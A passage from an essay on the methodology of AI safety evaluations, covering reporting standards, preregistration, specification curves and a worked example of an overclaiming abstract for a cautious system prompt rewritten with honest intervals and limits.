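McCaslin and colleagues describe STREAM as a standard for the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could satisfy it with a thorough account of a weak test. Version 1, from August 2025, deals with one model's report at a time. Its criteria include results under alternative conditions and predictions about future performance, both of which help readers judge how far a result extends. They do not cover how models were chosen or how an effect varies between them, since most developers report on a single model.

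NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The NAAIMES guidance still cited the draft in July. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends qualified claims, item-level results and, as an emerging practice, the release of transcripts. It names randomness in the model's responses and the choice of test items as two sources of variation for the statistical analysis. It also notes that prompt format and task environment can shift results without appearing in the margin of error.

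Neither source covers the variation between models, so a report could account for both and still leave readers unable to tell whether an intervention will help other models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft of guidance on 24 November. The draft is about measuring uplift, the extra help that people get from a model, and is open for comment until 22 February.

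The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Reuel and colleagues compare scores for the same model and benchmark from different sources, which can reveal that a result depends on the set-up. Their cards draw mainly on what evaluators have already published. This makes the cards much easier to adopt than a long form, but it also means they leave decisions such as pilot runs and commitments made before the test to other records. Software cannot recover these decisions if nobody wrote them down.

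An evaluator who follows all of these documents will therefore produce a result that others can check and perhaps repeat. The evaluator still has to report the target population, the rule for choosing models, the spread of effects and the prediction interval.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording a study's plan, with a date others can verify, before collecting the data. For a safety intervention, the plan should state the full claim, the smallest effect that would matter, and the rules for excluding answers. Readers can then tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards.

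The three institutes suggested preregistration after their joint exercise, and NAAIMES now calls it best practice. The NAAIMES version includes drafting and reviewing the results report before work on the model begins. This is useful because a researcher who draws up an empty table with a column for the prediction interval will see that the study needs more than two models.

Most of the plan does not depend on the model, so a developer can write it once, reuse it for every release, and record only the changes. This saves time, which matters because the usual objection to a plan is that it takes too long. McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure before a commercial release, and a plan that takes two weeks to approve may come too late. Exploratory work doesn't need a plan, provided that the evaluator labels it exploratory.

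A more serious objection is that models change too fast for a fixed plan. A vendor may withdraw one of the named models before the study begins, or release a better one halfway through. Instead of naming models, the evaluator can set a rule for choosing them, such as "the newest chat model with downloadable weights from each of these ten developers on 1 March", and state in the plan what happens if a model disappears. The study may still depart from the plan in some ways, and the evaluator can log these departures with reasons, as Gringras did in *Safety Under Scaffolding* after adding a model and replacing the main statistical analysis.

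Preregistration also proves less here than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and has to recruit patients, so it is hard to run one in secret first. Someone with access to a model can run a study overnight, see the results, and register the plan the next morning. A plan can avoid this problem by covering models released after its registration date, because nobody can have tried the intervention on them beforehand. Frequent releases make fixed plans awkward, but they also provide a regular supply of untested models.

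### Specification curves

Even a careful plan involves choices that other experts would make differently, so it should include a specification curve like the one in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The analyst plots the estimates from different combinations of choices, ordered from smallest to largest, and marks the choices behind each estimate underneath. Most combinations reuse the stored scores, so the curve takes little extra work unless a different scorer has to judge the responses again.

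The invented grid from the start, with models A, B and C and tests of 400 harmful requests and 100 truthfulness questions, is small enough to show a full set of results. With three ways of weighting the tests and four choices of models, there are 12 estimates of the cautious prompt's effect:

| Models included | Tests count equally | Items count equally | Harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
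| A, B and C | +3.0 | +4.0 | +4.7 |
| Without A | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Without B | +1.5 | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| Without C | +7.5 | +9.0 | +10.0 |

Changing the weights moves the estimate by at most 2.5 points, while leaving out one model moves it by up to 5.3, so the choice of models is more important to justify than the choice of weights. Someone who reported only the bottom right-hand figure would be reporting an effect more than three times as large as the one in the top left-hand corner.

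Model C got worse on both tests, but none of the 12 estimates is negative, so an evaluator could truthfully write that the prompt did not lower average scores under any specification. Every estimate in the table averages over at least two models, and adding more such averages would not show a loss in one of them. A specification curve of pooled effects therefore has to appear alongside the results for each model.

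The analyst also decides which options count as defensible. Adding many trivial variations of one favourable analysis can make a result look robust, so the list of options belongs in the preregistered plan.

### An abstract that overclaims, and a better one

Suppose a team tests a cautious system prompt on eight models from eight unrelated families. Each model answers 400 harmful requests, 400 harmless ones and 400 truthfulness questions, with no system prompt, with a neutral prompt and with the cautious prompt. The team writes this abstract:

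> We introduce CarePrompt, a system prompt that makes language models safer. In a large-scale evaluation with 28,800 responses from eight leading models, CarePrompt significantly improved safety (+9.0 points, p < 0.001) with no significant loss of performance. The improvement generalises across model families, so developers can add CarePrompt to any chat model.

Every number in it could be correct. But the 9 points are measured against no prompt, and the neutral prompt of equal length accounts for 3 of them. The p-value applies only to the eight models, while the last sentence makes a claim about all chat models. "Performance" means only the truthfulness score, which doesn't count the harmless requests that the models began to refuse.

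Compared with the neutral prompt, the eight effects on refusal of harmful requests were +14, +11, +9, +8, +6, +5, +1 and −6 points. With models as the unit, their average of +6.0 has a p-value of about 0.03. A better abstract would be:

> We tested one cautious system prompt on eight chat models from eight families, using the versions available in June 2026. We chose its wording from 12 candidates using a separate set of requests. Compared with a neutral prompt of equal length, the cautious prompt raised refusal of 400 openly harmful requests by an average of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval across models: 0.8 to 11.2). Effects ranged from −6 to +14 points, and the 95% prediction interval for another model of this kind is −9.6 to +21.6. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 3.0 points. All requests were single English messages, and the models had no tools. We registered both refusal comparisons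 in advance and added the truthfulness analysis later. The developer of one tested model funded the study. We recommend that anyone adopting the prompt first test it on their own model.

This version is longer and less exciting, but a developer can act on it. Under the usual assumptions, the prompt has about a one in five chance of lowering the next model's refusal of harmful requests, which is a good reason to run a test first. The main results fit in one table, with effects in percentage points:

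| Outcome | Average effect (95% interval across models) | Range by model | 95% prediction interval | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | +6.0 (+0.8 to +11.2) | −6 to +14 | −9.6 to +21.6 | 1 of 8 |
| Harmless requests refused | +3.0 (+1.3 to +4.7) | 0 to +6 | −2.0 to +8.0 | 7 of 8 |
| Truthful answers (unplanned) | −0.5 (−2.0 to +1.0) | −3 to +2 | −4.9 to +3.9 | 4 of 8 |
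| **Untested conditions** | Disguised requests, longer conversations, other languages, tools, later models | | | |

A second table should name each model and give its scores in all three conditions. A company that already uses the model with the 6-point loss needs that figure more than it needs the average. With 400 requests per condition, the loss is only about two standard errors from zero if the runs are independent, so the company should repeat the test before rejecting the prompt.
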